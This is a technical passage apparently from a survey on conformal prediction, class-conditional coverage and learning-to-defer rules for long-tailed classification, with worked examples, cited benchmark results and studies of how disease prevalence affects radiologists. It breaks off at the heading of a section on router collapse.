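The standard guarantee, called marginal, holds on average over all cases, so each class counts in proportion to its frequency. A class that makes up less than 10% of the cases can be missing from every prediction set without violating a 90% guarantee.

Class-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each class from that class's own calibration cases. For a new input, it compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold to decide whether the label enters the prediction set. The coverage guarantee then holds within every class. With two classes, the inputs whose sets contain a given label form that class's region in the error-ceiling problem, and the inputs whose sets contain both labels form the ambiguity region.

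The table applies both versions to the three-region example, using the exact proportions as calibration data.

| Threshold | Set in region A | Set in region B | Set in region C | Inclusion rate, head | Inclusion rate, tail | Cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all, α = 10% | head | head | empty | 98.9% | 0% | 970 |
| By class, α = 10% | head and tail | tail | tail | 93.7% | 100% | 100 |
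| By class, α = 20% | head | tail | tail | 93.7% | 80% | 1,000 |

With a single threshold, the system abstains on region C, as it did under Chow's rule, and no prediction set contains the true label of a tail case. Separate thresholds for each class fix this, but at α = 10% the system abstains on all 900 cases in region A, because the tail class cannot reach 90% coverage without the ten tail cases there.

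### Thresholds by predicted class

The per-class temperatures and the filter-by-class method described earlier also treat classes separately, but by predicted class. If the classifier labels a tail case as head, the system checks it against the head threshold, so changing the tail threshold has no effect on it. In the three-region example with the original labels, this happens to 30 of the 50 tail cases.

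A guarantee for each predicted class has the same gap. Suppose a clinic requires each label to be right in at least 95% of the cases accepted with it. The head label is right in 940 of 970 cases, or 96.9%, so the system accepts all of them. The tail label is right in only 20 of 30 cases, so the system abstains on region C. This meets the clinic's requirement, but every tail case the system accepts is mislabeled as head.

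The true class is unknown when the system has to decide, so the system cannot look up the right threshold. Class-conditional conformal prediction instead tests every label on every input. At α = 20%, the tail label enters the set whenever its probability is at least 28.6%, even if the head label has 71.4%. A method that chooses the threshold by predicted class can get some of the same benefit by relabelling first, as filter-by-class does when it divides by the class proportions. That moves region B to the tail label, so the only tail cases still under the head threshold are the ten in region A.

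### A test on drug screening

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the difference between the two guarantees on four public datasets of chemical compounds. Each dataset has two classes, such as compounds that cross the blood-brain barrier and compounds that don't. They trained a random forest on half of the compounds, calibrated it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. They set α = 10% and used ten random splits.

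| Dataset | Share of minority class | Minority inclusion rate, one threshold | Minority inclusion rate, by class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP (blood–brain barrier) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 SR-ARE (stress response) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxicity in clinical trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

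On BBBP, a single threshold gave an overall inclusion rate of 90.2% against a 90% target, so checking only the average would not have revealed a problem. The majority class was at 98.1%. Because the overall rate is a weighted average, the minority's shortfall equals the majority's surplus times the ratio of majority to minority class size. A surplus of 8.1 points and a ratio of 3.26 give a shortfall of 26 points, close to the measured 25. The surplus can never exceed 10 points, which limits the shortfall on BBBP to about 33. In ClinTox, the minority class is so small that its label could be missing from every prediction set without pulling the overall rate below the target, and it was missing from nearly all of them. The ClinTox figures are coarse because each test split has only about 28 minority compounds.

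Other types of model had the same problem as random forests. On BBBP, the minority inclusion rate with one threshold was 63.3% for a graph neural network and 72.4% for a language model pretrained on chemical formulas. Poor calibration doesn't explain the problem, since the random forest's ECE was only about 4%. Many of the confident mistakes involved ordinary structures. Of 13 minority compounds built on a plain benzene ring, the model was confidently wrong about nine. Such rings occur in both classes, so they are little help in telling the classes apart, much like the shared appearance in region A.

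Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov scored a correct answer as +1, a wrong answer as −5 and a laboratory test as −0.5. With one threshold, the system accepted 84% of minority compounds in BBBP and was right about 58.4% of those, for a total of −1,337 over 1,000 minority decisions. With calibration by class, it accepted 87% and was right about 88.8% of those, for a total of +220. A classifier that never abstained and was also right 58.4% of the time would score −1,496. The gain from calibrating by class stayed positive when they varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 50 and the penalty for a test from 0.2 to 2.

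These sums leave out the majority class, for which calibrating by class makes results worse. The sets held 1.26 labels on average, so about 26% of all compounds got both labels. Only 13% of minority compounds did, which implies about 30% for the majority. The majority's inclusion rate also fell from 98.1% to 89.6%. With the same weights for each outcome, 1,000 majority decisions are worth roughly +860 with one threshold and −70 with thresholds by class. For 1,000 compounds in the dataset's own proportions, calibrating by class gains about 370 on the minority and loses about 720 on the majority. It is better overall only if a minority decision matters about twice as much as a majority one. That may well be true in drug screening, but it is a judgement about how much each outcome matters, as it was for Chow's rule.

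### How many calibration cases a class needs

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires calibration data from every class. With m cases from a class, the threshold is the score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. This position exists only if m is at least 1/α − 1, so the minimum is 9 cases at an error level of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that the threshold is infinite with fewer cases. Every prediction set then contains the class.

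Choosing a different threshold would not help. With five calibration cases, a new case has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than all of them, so even a threshold at the highest calibration score would miss 17% of the time, more than the 10% allowed.

Suppose a system answers only when the prediction set contains a single label. If one class has too few calibration cases, its label is in every set, so the only answer the system can give is that label. If two classes have too few, every set contains at least two labels and the system never answers.

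A class that meets the minimum number of calibration cases can still have an unreliable threshold. With ten cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. The true inclusion rate falls below 80% if all ten cases come from the lowest 80% of the class's scores, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a clinic has only one. With hundreds of classes this small, dozens could have true inclusion rates below 80%.

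Ding and colleagues therefore group classes whose scores have similar distributions and compute one threshold for each group. Even without imbalance, a single threshold can work much better for some classes than others. On ImageNet, one that included the right label for 89.8% of images overall did so for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs. Grouping works well when each class has some data. Classes with too little data to be placed in a group get the threshold computed from all calibration cases, so grouping doesn't help the rarest classes.

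### Long-tailed data with many classes

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses a weaker target, macro-coverage. This is the unweighted average of the inclusion rates of all classes, so a species with three photographs counts as much as one with thousands. For a given macro-coverage, including every label for which P(y | x)/P(y) exceeds a threshold gives the smallest sets on average. Logit adjustment divides by the class prior in the same way. The method estimates both probabilities and calibrates a single threshold in the standard way.

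Ding, Fermanian and Salmon tested it on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs covering 1,081 species, at a target of 90%.

| Method | Average labels per set | Species with an inclusion rate of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, ordinary score | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, score divided by class prior | 2.57 | 180 |
| Thresholds by class | 780 | 0 |

One extra label per set more than halves the number of badly served species. Another method takes a weighted average of the single threshold and each class's own threshold, after replacing infinite thresholds with the highest possible score. With 99% of the weight on the class's own threshold, the average set shrank from 780 labels to 7.6. The proven overall guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α, but the overall rate in the experiments stayed close to 1 − α.

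Lists of two or three labels are useful to a botanist who can compare a plant with pictures of each candidate. They are less useful to a system that accepts only single labels, because adding a rare label to a one-label set turns a confident answer into an abstention. The extra referrals do come with a short list that includes the rare species more often, though.

Calibrating the adjusted score in the standard way still guarantees only the average coverage over all cases. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) guarantees the average over classes by weighting the calibration cases so that each class has the same total weight. The user has to lower α by the largest weight of any single case. With 1,081 equally weighted species, this reduction is at most 0.1 percentage points, even if a species has just one calibration case. Guaranteeing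 the average over classes therefore takes far less data than guaranteeing coverage for each class separately.

The guarantee is still an average, and a system could reach 90% by always including nine tenths of the species and never including the rest. Species without calibration cases are treated as if their scores were infinite, so if they make up more than 10% of the weight, every set contains all labels. The user can avoid this by giving these species less weight or none, but this reduces or removes their part in the guarantee.

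*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* proposes TACP, which changes the scores of head labels only. It penalises head labels that the classifier ranks low, so that they drop out of the set. The common threshold then has to rise to keep the overall rate at 90%, and the higher threshold lets in more tail labels. On a version of ImageNet-LT with an imbalance ratio of 25, TACP cut the gap between the inclusion rates of head and tail classes from 7.5 to 1.2 points, while the average set grew from 15.4 to 17.9 labels.

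*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* also reports results for a simpler method that did nearly as well as TACP. It uses one threshold for all head classes and another for all tail classes, which cut the gap to 2.0 points with 17.2 labels per set. Two thresholds seem the better default because they guarantee the inclusion rate for each group, whereas TACP guarantees only the overall rate. Neither method ensures much about the inclusion rate of a single class. A softer version of TACP, with a penalty that depends on each class's frequency, lowered the average distance between a class's inclusion rate and the target only from 19.0 to 15.9 points. Using a separate threshold for each class gave sets of about 943 of the 1,000 labels.

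### Classes with no calibration cases

Training usually uses most of the examples of a rare class. The median species has only three held-out photographs in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist 2018. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) tries to predict a threshold for classes with no calibration cases.

For each class with enough data, the method computes the difference between the class's own threshold and the common one. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this difference from nine features of the class. Eight come from the network's last layer, such as the length of the class's weight vector and its distance from the weight vectors of competing classes. The distance is included because a class with close neighbours is easily confused with them. The regression then predicts a correction for every class, including those without data. Applying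 the corrections in full does great harm, because one badly predicted correction can ruin the result for the worst class, so the method typically applies about a tenth of each. Finally, it shifts all thresholds to restore the overall guarantee for the classes with calibration data.

One test of the method used ImageNet with all calibration cases deleted for 300 of the 1,000 classes. At the same average set size, the method raised the lowest inclusion rate among those classes by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). Thresholds tuned on the test labels raised it by 14.0 points. None of the eight existing methods in the main comparison had a clear effect. But simply grouping classes by the features used in the regression gained 5.4 points, so the regression itself may add little.

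The method showed no improvement on two truly long-tailed datasets, the full Pl@ntNet-300K and iNaturalist 2018. Octadion and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement, because even thresholds tuned on the test labels showed no gain when classes had fewer than about 35 test images. The method gained 1.9 points when they kept only the 98 Pl@ntNet species with at least 75 test images, but those are among the best-photographed species and make up less than a tenth of the total. A similar restriction on iNaturalist produced no gain, because the regression predicted so poorly that the method set its correction to zero in every split.

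The ImageNet result is also weak evidence about real tail classes. The 300 classes had no calibration cases but kept their training images, so the network had learned their weight vectors from plenty of data. When Octadion and colleagues distorted those vectors by about as much as the vectors of rare species in Pl@ntNet-300K differ from the rest, the gain of 5.8 points became a loss of 1.4 points. No method can guarantee an inclusion rate for a single class without labelled cases from it, so for the rarest classes the remaining options are to collect more examples or to send more cases to someone who knows the class.

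## Deferral rules that compare the model with the expert

Deferring a rare case to an expert helps only when the expert is more likely than the model to get it right, and a confidence threshold does not compare their accuracy. The three-region example avoided this problem by assuming a specialist who never makes mistakes. Real specialists make mistakes, so a deferral rule needs an estimate of how likely the expert is to be right on each case, and that likelihood may also be lower for rare classes.

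### The optimal rule for one expert

Let m(x) be the probability that the model labels input x correctly, and e(x) the probability that the expert does. A wrong answer costs 1 whoever gives it, and each referral costs an additional c for the expert's time. For a single case:

Keeping it has expected cost 1 − m(x); deferring it has expected cost 1 − e(x) + c.

Deferring is cheaper exactly when e(x) − m(x) > c.

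As with Chow's rule, choosing the lower-cost option for every case minimises the total cost. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for a referral cost of zero, and Jitkrittum and colleagues extend the result to positive costs. If e(x) is always 1, the rule becomes Chow's rule. With a referral budget, the comparison is the same, but c is set to the level that uses up the budget, or to zero if the expert is better on too few cases to use it up. When the expert has information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, e(x) is an average over all the patients whose images look like x.

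The table compares the rule with a confidence threshold of 0.70 at a referral cost of 0.05. The first case belongs to a rare class that the expert also finds hard.

| Case | Model right | Expert right | Gain from deferring | Optimal rule | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class, hard for both | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | keep | defer |
| Easy for the expert | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.18 | defer | keep |

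The threshold makes the wrong choice in both cases, as would any other threshold between 0.55 and 0.80. With 100 cases of each kind, both rules refer 100 cases to the expert. Under the threshold, the expert makes 50 errors and the model makes 20, for a total of 70. Under the optimal rule, the expert makes 2 errors and the model makes 45, for a total of 47.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that each wrong decision adds to the loss by the distance between e(x) − m(x) and c, which is 0.10 for the first case and 0.13 for the second. A rule can therefore make many mistakes on cases where the model and the expert are about equally good without adding much to the loss.

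The optimal rule weights all errors equally, so rare classes get no extra weight. With a perfect specialist, the rule still defers region C of the three-region example first, as Chow's rule does. To give rare classes more weight, one can replace the two error probabilities with expected losses and defer when doing so reduces the expected loss by more than c.

This is simpler than minimising balanced error on accepted cases, where each abstention changed the weight of the remaining errors. Here every patient gets a final diagnosis from the model or the expert, so each class's error rate is always computed over the whole class, and the case-by-case argument holds again.

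### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on m(x) gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if m(x) and m(x) − e(x) rank the cases in the same order. An expert who is equally reliable on every case meets this condition, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. The researchers tested a similar case on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a network with two hidden units deferred to a ResNet-56 that was almost always right. Deferring based on confidence was competitive with the learned rules.

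Confidence can still rank cases correctly for deferral when the expert's accuracy varies. Suppose the model's chance of being right falls from 0.80 on an easy case to 0.55 on a hard one, and the expert's falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The gain from deferring rises from 0.15 to 0.30, so the hard case, where the model is less confident, should be deferred first. Confidence gives the wrong order only if the expert's accuracy falls by more than the model's, as in the table above, where the expert's fell by 0.48 and the model's by 0.25.

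Overlapping diseases can easily produce such a drop. In the three-region example, the model is right in 71.4% of region B cases and 66.7% of region C cases. Suppose the specialist is right in 95% of cases in region B but only 70% in region C, where the images resemble a disease that few doctors have seen. Referring the 30 cases in region C avoids one error on average, while referring 30 cases from region B avoids about seven. A confidence threshold refers region C first, but at a referral cost of 0.05, the optimal rule leaves region C with the model.

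The deferral condition depends on the model's true probability of being right, which softmax confidence estimates poorly on long-tailed data. A confidence threshold can therefore fail even with a uniformly reliable expert, because the model's mistakes don't reliably receive lower scores than its correct predictions.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three settings in which deferring based on confidence tends to fail. One is when the second model is a specialist that works well only on some classes. Another is when some examples have labels so noisy that neither model can beat chance, and a confidence threshold wastes deferrals on them. The third is when the class proportions change between training and use, as they do in long-tailed benchmarks with a balanced test set.

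### Are human experts also weaker on rare cases?

Human accuracy varies between classes even when the classes are equally common. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator from the labels that crowd workers gave CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. The simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses.

Rarity can lower an expert's accuracy further. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

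The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The setting may explain some of it, since readers in the laboratory knew they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues consider this unlikely because readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

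Laboratory experiments have found similar effects outside medicine. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people searched displays for a target and missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

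The main cause seems to be that readers want stronger signs before they report a cancer when cancers are rare. Loss of skill seems to matter less. Evans and colleagues cite earlier work in which prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, so readers could still tell cancers from healthy cases equally well. The stricter threshold closely resembles the effect of the class prior on a classifier, and it pushes the expert's errors in the same direction as the model's. When the model labels a tail case as head, the expert is therefore also inclined to give the common answer.

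A deferral rule can change the expert's error rates by changing the mix of cases the expert receives. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Without AI support, the radiologists flagged 81% of the cancers for recall and cleared 67% of the healthy women. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, the rates for the same mammograms were 61% and 98%.

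The new readers had no access to earlier images or medical histories, which may account for part of the fall in specificity. Still, the change is large enough to matter for any rule based on e(x). If a clinic measures its radiologists on a set with many cancers, it will overestimate the share of cancers they find in ordinary work and underestimate the share of healthy patients they clear. A rule that sends them mostly suspicious cases would shift both rates again, so the clinic would have to measure e(x) on a queue like the one the rule produces.

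Evidence from screening programmes suggests that triage need not do harm. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that workflows in which AI sorts the mammograms kept cancer detection steady, at 1.02 times the usual rate, and reduced recalls by 11%. Detection held steady partly because each study used a threshold chosen to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity.

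Retraining readers to resist the effect is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one set of experiments tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms.

All of these studies test whether people notice a rare target among many normal images. Naming one of a thousand species is a different task, and a botanist who has spent years on a rare genus may be far better on tail classes than any model trained on five photographs of each. Whether the expert is weaker on rare or common classes therefore has to be measured for each task, and learned deferral rules are one way to do this from examples.

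### Training the model and the deferral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. Their network has one output for each of the K classes and one extra output for "defer", and the softmax runs over all K + 1. Write p_y for the share that the true class receives and p_defer for the share of the extra output. The loss for one training example is

−log p_y − [expert is right] × log p_defer,

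where the bracket is 1 if the expert labelled the example correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second rewards deferral, but only on examples that the expert gets right.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this loss is lowest when

p_i = P(i | x) / (1 + e(x)) and p_defer = e(x) / (1 + e(x)).

All the outputs share the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when e(x) exceeds the largest class probability. This is the optimal rule when c = 0. In the case where the largest class probability is 0.80 and e(x) is 0.98, the class gets 0.80/1.98, or 40%, and "defer" gets 49%, so the system defers. In the case with 0.55 and 0.50, the class gets 37% and "defer" gets 33%, so the model answers. Later work, such as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), accounts for the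 expert's time by letting the loss for deferring be a multiple of the expert's error plus a constant.

A simpler method first trains the classifier, then trains a second network to predict whether the expert will be right, and compares the two confidences. In theory this leads to the same rule. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then uses capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway. In their example, the expert always labels a majority group correctly, and a straight line could separate the classes within a minority group. A linear classifier trained on both groups fits neither well, when it should fit the minority and leave the majority to the expert.

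In 200 synthetic trials of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing separate confidences. The gain depended on a weight in the loss that made the classifier ignore every example the expert got right. With the standard loss, the two methods performed equally well.

The advantage was smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, the simulated expert was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, and joint training gained about one point on average. It gained much more with only 2,000 training images, reaching 70.1% accuracy compared with 62.3% for the separate networks. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two.

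When Narasimhan and colleagues used the loss for abstention, it did worse than Chow's rule on two of their three long-tailed benchmarks. The earlier results might still seem promising for deferral on long-tailed data, because a classifier could concentrate on the tail if the expert covered the head.

Computing the loss also requires knowing whether the expert is right on each training example, which is expensive when the expert is a person. Mozannar and Sontag tested a version that needs fewer annotations, using the simulated CIFAR-10 annotator. They trained a network on annotations for 5,000 images to predict the annotator's mistakes, and used its predictions in place of annotations for the other 50,000. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone and 95.1% for a system with separately trained confidences. In a long-tailed dataset, the 5,000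 annotated images would include very few from each tail class, so the network's predictions would be least reliable for those classes.

A low total error also doesn't ensure that groups are treated equally. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for offensive tweets with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured how much the share of harmless tweets that were flagged differed between the two groups. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the system that compared the classifier's confidence with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure.

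### Learning the difference for fixed models

When retraining is impractical, post-hoc deferral leaves both predictors unchanged and trains only a small network g(x) to estimate the gain from deferring. Jitkrittum and colleagues study three versions for cascades, where the expert is a larger model.

| Estimator | What g learns to predict | Defer when |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, otherwise 0 | g(x) > c |
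| Diff-Prob | the second model's probability for the true label minus the first's | g(x) > c |
| MaxProb | the second model's confidence | g(x) minus the first model's confidence > c |

Diff-01 follows most directly from the optimal rule. Its target, averaged over inputs like x, is the share of cases where only the second model is right minus the share where only the first is. This equals e(x) − m(x), because the cases both get right cancel out. Training with squared error pushes g(x) towards that average. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the resulting rule's expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most twice the root-mean-square error of g.

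Diff-01 is also the only one of the three that works directly with a human expert, because it needs the expert's answers but no probabilities. Another weakness of MaxProb is that it relies on the second model's confidence, even though a network trained almost entirely on dogs can assign very high confidence to its prediction for a photograph of a teapot.

The small network receives the first model's ten highest probabilities, their overall spread (the entropy) and the predicted class, but not the image. It therefore takes little compute, and it decides without running the second model. The predicted class lets it learn, for example, that the first model's predictions of one class are often wrong in a way the second model can correct. But if a tail case and a head case produce the same probabilities, they get the same decision. The rule therefore can't distinguish the ten tail cases in region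 A from the 890 head cases, and neither could any other rule based on the first model's output.

Post-hoc rules help little in two situations. If the second model's probabilities are close to the true ones, predicting its confidence is the task the first model already performs, so g adds nothing. If the second model's errors follow no pattern that g can detect, g can at best predict their average, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

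### The long-tailed CIFAR-100 test

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the estimators on versions of CIFAR-100 with 100, 50 or 25 head classes. Each head class had 500 training images, and each remaining class, the tail, had 50. A ResNet-8 deferred to the much deeper ResNet-56. They trained both models on the same images and used a balanced test set.

With 100 head classes there is no tail, and the learned rules did little or no better than confidence-based deferral. Their advantage grew as the number of head classes fell to 50 and then to 25, most clearly for Diff-01. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that the ResNet-56 does better on tail classes overall, and that Diff-01 learns to defer tail images to it.

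This tail is mild compared with those in the benchmarks described earlier. The imbalance ratio is only 10, and 50 images per class is above the limit of 20 that Narasimhan and colleagues use. With 25 head classes, the tail classes make up 23% of the training images but 75% of the test images, so a rule that learns to defer tail images improves accuracy on most of the test set. On naturally long-tailed test data, the same rule would affect few cases and barely change overall accuracy, though it would still matter for balanced error.

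This expert's strengths are also easier to predict than a person's. The ResNet-56 is better on the tail because it is a stronger version of the same kind of model. A doctor may be better on different cases, and the first model's probabilities may be less useful for predicting which ones.

In a different test, Diff-01 overfitted badly, doing well on the images used to train the deferral rule but not on new ones. In this test, a small network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes deferred to a dog specialist, which had trained on every dog image but only 8% of the others. The specialist had learned something about the other classes, which made it harder to predict where it would do better than the small network.

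The network g had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units, but the CIFAR-100 version still had about 8,200 adjustable weights, and Jitkrittum and colleagues trained it on 5,000 images. They penalized large weights and report that limiting the size of g helps.

Most of those images carry little information, because the target is zero whenever the model and the expert are both right or both wrong. Suppose a rare class has ten held-out cases, the model is right 80% of the time on that class and the expert 98%, and their mistakes are independent. The true gain from deferring is 0.18, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so ten cases cannot reliably show that the gain exceeds a referral penalty of 0.05. With 100 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.04. Data from similar classes can improve the network's estimate, but only if the expert's strengths are similar there.

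### Density-ratio losses

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, define one ideal distribution for the model and another for the expert. Each is a reweighted version of the data on which that predictor does well, and a penalty keeps it close to the original data. The system defers when an input is more typical of the expert's ideal distribution than of the model's.

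In the version used in practice, each labelled example has two weights, one based on the model's answer and one based on the expert's. Each weight is exp(−loss/γ), where the temperature γ controls how strongly errors reduce the weight. For example, if γ is 0.5, a right answer with loss 0 gives a weight of 1, and a wrong answer with loss 1 gives a weight of 0.14.

The system has to decide without calling the expert, so a small network learns to estimate the ratio of the two distributions. For every example, training pulls the score s(x) towards +1 with the model's weight and towards −1 with the expert's weight. With squared error, the best score is

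s(x) = (w_model − w_expert) / (w_model + w_expert),

where the two weights are averages over inputs like x. The cases with the lowest scores go to the expert first.

The numerator resembles the difference that Diff-01 estimates, but the denominator changes the order of the cases. Soen and colleagues show that as γ approaches zero, the score becomes m(x) − e(x) divided by m(x) + e(x). It therefore gives more priority to cases that both the model and the expert often get wrong. With γ = 0.5, the case in which the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 98% has a score of −0.09. A case in which the model is right 10% of the time and the expert 20% has a score of −0.16, so it is referred first, although referring it avoids fewer errors (0.10 compared with 0.18).

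When the referral cost is zero, this makes no difference, since the score is negative exactly when the expert is better. For a positive cost, Soen and colleagues recover the optimal rule by giving the expert a lower temperature than the model. At a cost of 0.05 and a model temperature of 0.5, the expert's temperature should be about 0.43. Their main experiments, however, used equal temperatures and varied the threshold. On ImageNet, equal temperatures with squared error mostly did better than the settings that match the theory.

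Those ImageNet tests repeat the dog-specialist set-up. The first model classifies 67.6% of images correctly. The table gives the combined system's accuracy when it defers a quarter of the images.

| Share of non-dog images in the expert's training | Expert alone | Random deferral | Confidence | Diff-01 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| 4% | 43.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
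| 2% | 34.1% | 59.2% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

When the expert had trained on everything, confidence was almost as good as the learned rules. With a specialist, the learned rules beat confidence by two to three points, but every rule in the last two rows did worse than never deferring. Dogs make up only about 12% of the classes, so a system that must defer a quarter of its cases has to send the specialist many images that aren't dogs. A clinic with a narrow specialist should therefore treat its referral budget as an upper limit that it doesn't have to reach.

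Soen and colleagues also tested modified versions of CIFAR-100 and two medical datasets, with noisy labels, long tails or specialist experts. One of the medical datasets, DermaMNIST, is a low-resolution version of HAM10000. The density-ratio rules came first or second in the modified settings and consistently beat confidence thresholds. On unmodified data, the methods performed similarly.

Diff-01 still did better than a confidence threshold on long-tailed CIFAR-100, which had 25 head classes. The smaller model alone classified about 39.7% of images correctly, and the larger one about 44.1%. When the system deferred a tenth of the images to the larger model, accuracy was 40.2% with random deferral, 40.7% with a confidence threshold and 41.8% with Diff-01. Diff-01 therefore improved on the smaller model's accuracy by about twice as much as the confidence threshold did, with the same number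 of deferrals.

Diff-01 did not help on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, where the expert was a tumour specialist. With a quarter of the cases deferred, its accuracy was about 85%, no better than the first model alone, while the better density-ratio rule reached about 87%. Soen and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. Their choice of loss mattered too, because a second density-ratio rule also lost accuracy and varied more between runs.

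Density-ratio losses therefore seem a safer default when one cannot check the result for each dataset. Diff-01 has the better record on long tails, but that record comes from one small image collection. Soen and colleagues repeated the training of the deferral rule 11 times with the same two base models, so the reported variation does not show how the ranking might change with other models.

### How much of the gain comes from clean data

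The learned rules in this comparison had an advantage over the confidence threshold because Soen and colleagues trained them on a separate, balanced set with 50 images from each class. They trained the base models on long-tailed images. For the 75 tail classes, the balanced set had 3,750 images, as many as the base models' whole training set contained. It also had the same class proportions as the test set.

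Some of the gain could therefore come from correcting the class prior, without learning anything about the expert. Head classes were 10 times as common as tail classes in training, so the model's predictions of head classes are less reliable on balanced data than its confidence suggests. A rule trained on balanced data can learn this and defer those predictions if the larger model does better. Logit adjustment could correct some of them without deferral.

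In one comparison on the full, balanced CIFAR-100, where the held-out set has the same class proportions as the training set, Diff-01 beat confidence by only 0.4 points at a 10% deferral rate. On the long-tailed version, it led by 1.1 points. Extra data therefore helps little when the proportions stay the same. The larger lead could come from correcting the class prior, but it also fits Jitkrittum and colleagues' explanation that the larger model is better on the tail.

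MaxProb learns from the second model's confidence and never uses the true labels of the held-out images, so it can compare the two models but cannot detect that both are biased towards head classes. Soen and colleagues found that it did clearly worse than their own rules on nearly all the damaged datasets, including the long-tailed one. This suggests that the true labels matter a good deal, although they also protect a rule against an overconfident expert.

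Clean labels are not enough, because the form of the estimator also matters. Soen and colleagues also tested an older two-stage loss that used the same held-out images and labels. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, it matched the confidence threshold when the system deferred a tenth of the images and did slightly worse when the system deferred a quarter.

The clean data probably explain a substantial part of Diff-01's lead, but the experiments do not show exactly how much. A fairer baseline would apply logit adjustment to both base models before setting a confidence threshold. The adjustment needs only the class frequencies, and if it removed most of the lead, a clinic could skip training a deferral rule.

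The question matters in practice because few organisations have such a held-out set. Building one requires finding dozens of examples of every rare class, and an organisation that had them could also use them to retrain the model. With a human expert, each of the 5,000 images would need the expert's opinion as well as a reliable true label, which might take more of the expert's time than the deferral rule would save in its first months.

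## Training a router when some experts are rarely the right choice

A router is a deferral rule that chooses which of several experts receives each deferred case. If one expert is the best choice for most inputs, the router can send that expert nearly everything, much as a classifier trained on long-tailed data favours the head classes. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this situation expert imbalance and propose a training method for it in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*.

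### Rare classes and rarely needed experts

Expert imbalance can occur with or without label imbalance. Suppose a clinic sees 900 moles and 100 rare tumours and employs a general dermatologist and a tumour specialist. If the dermatologist is better on every mole and the specialist is better on every tumour, the two kinds of imbalance coincide. A router that never chooses the specialist then sends every tumour to the expert who is worse on tumours.

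Now suppose the first doctor is better at reading phone photographs and the second at reading magnified images, and the clinic receives equal numbers of both. The labels are still imbalanced by 9 to 1, but each doctor is the right choice for half the cases. A multiple-choice exam can have the opposite pattern, where the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters A to D but one language model is the best choice for more than 80% of the questions. Correcting for letter frequency would not help a router there, because the correct letter does not indicate which model to use.

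### Two-stage deferral and its collapse

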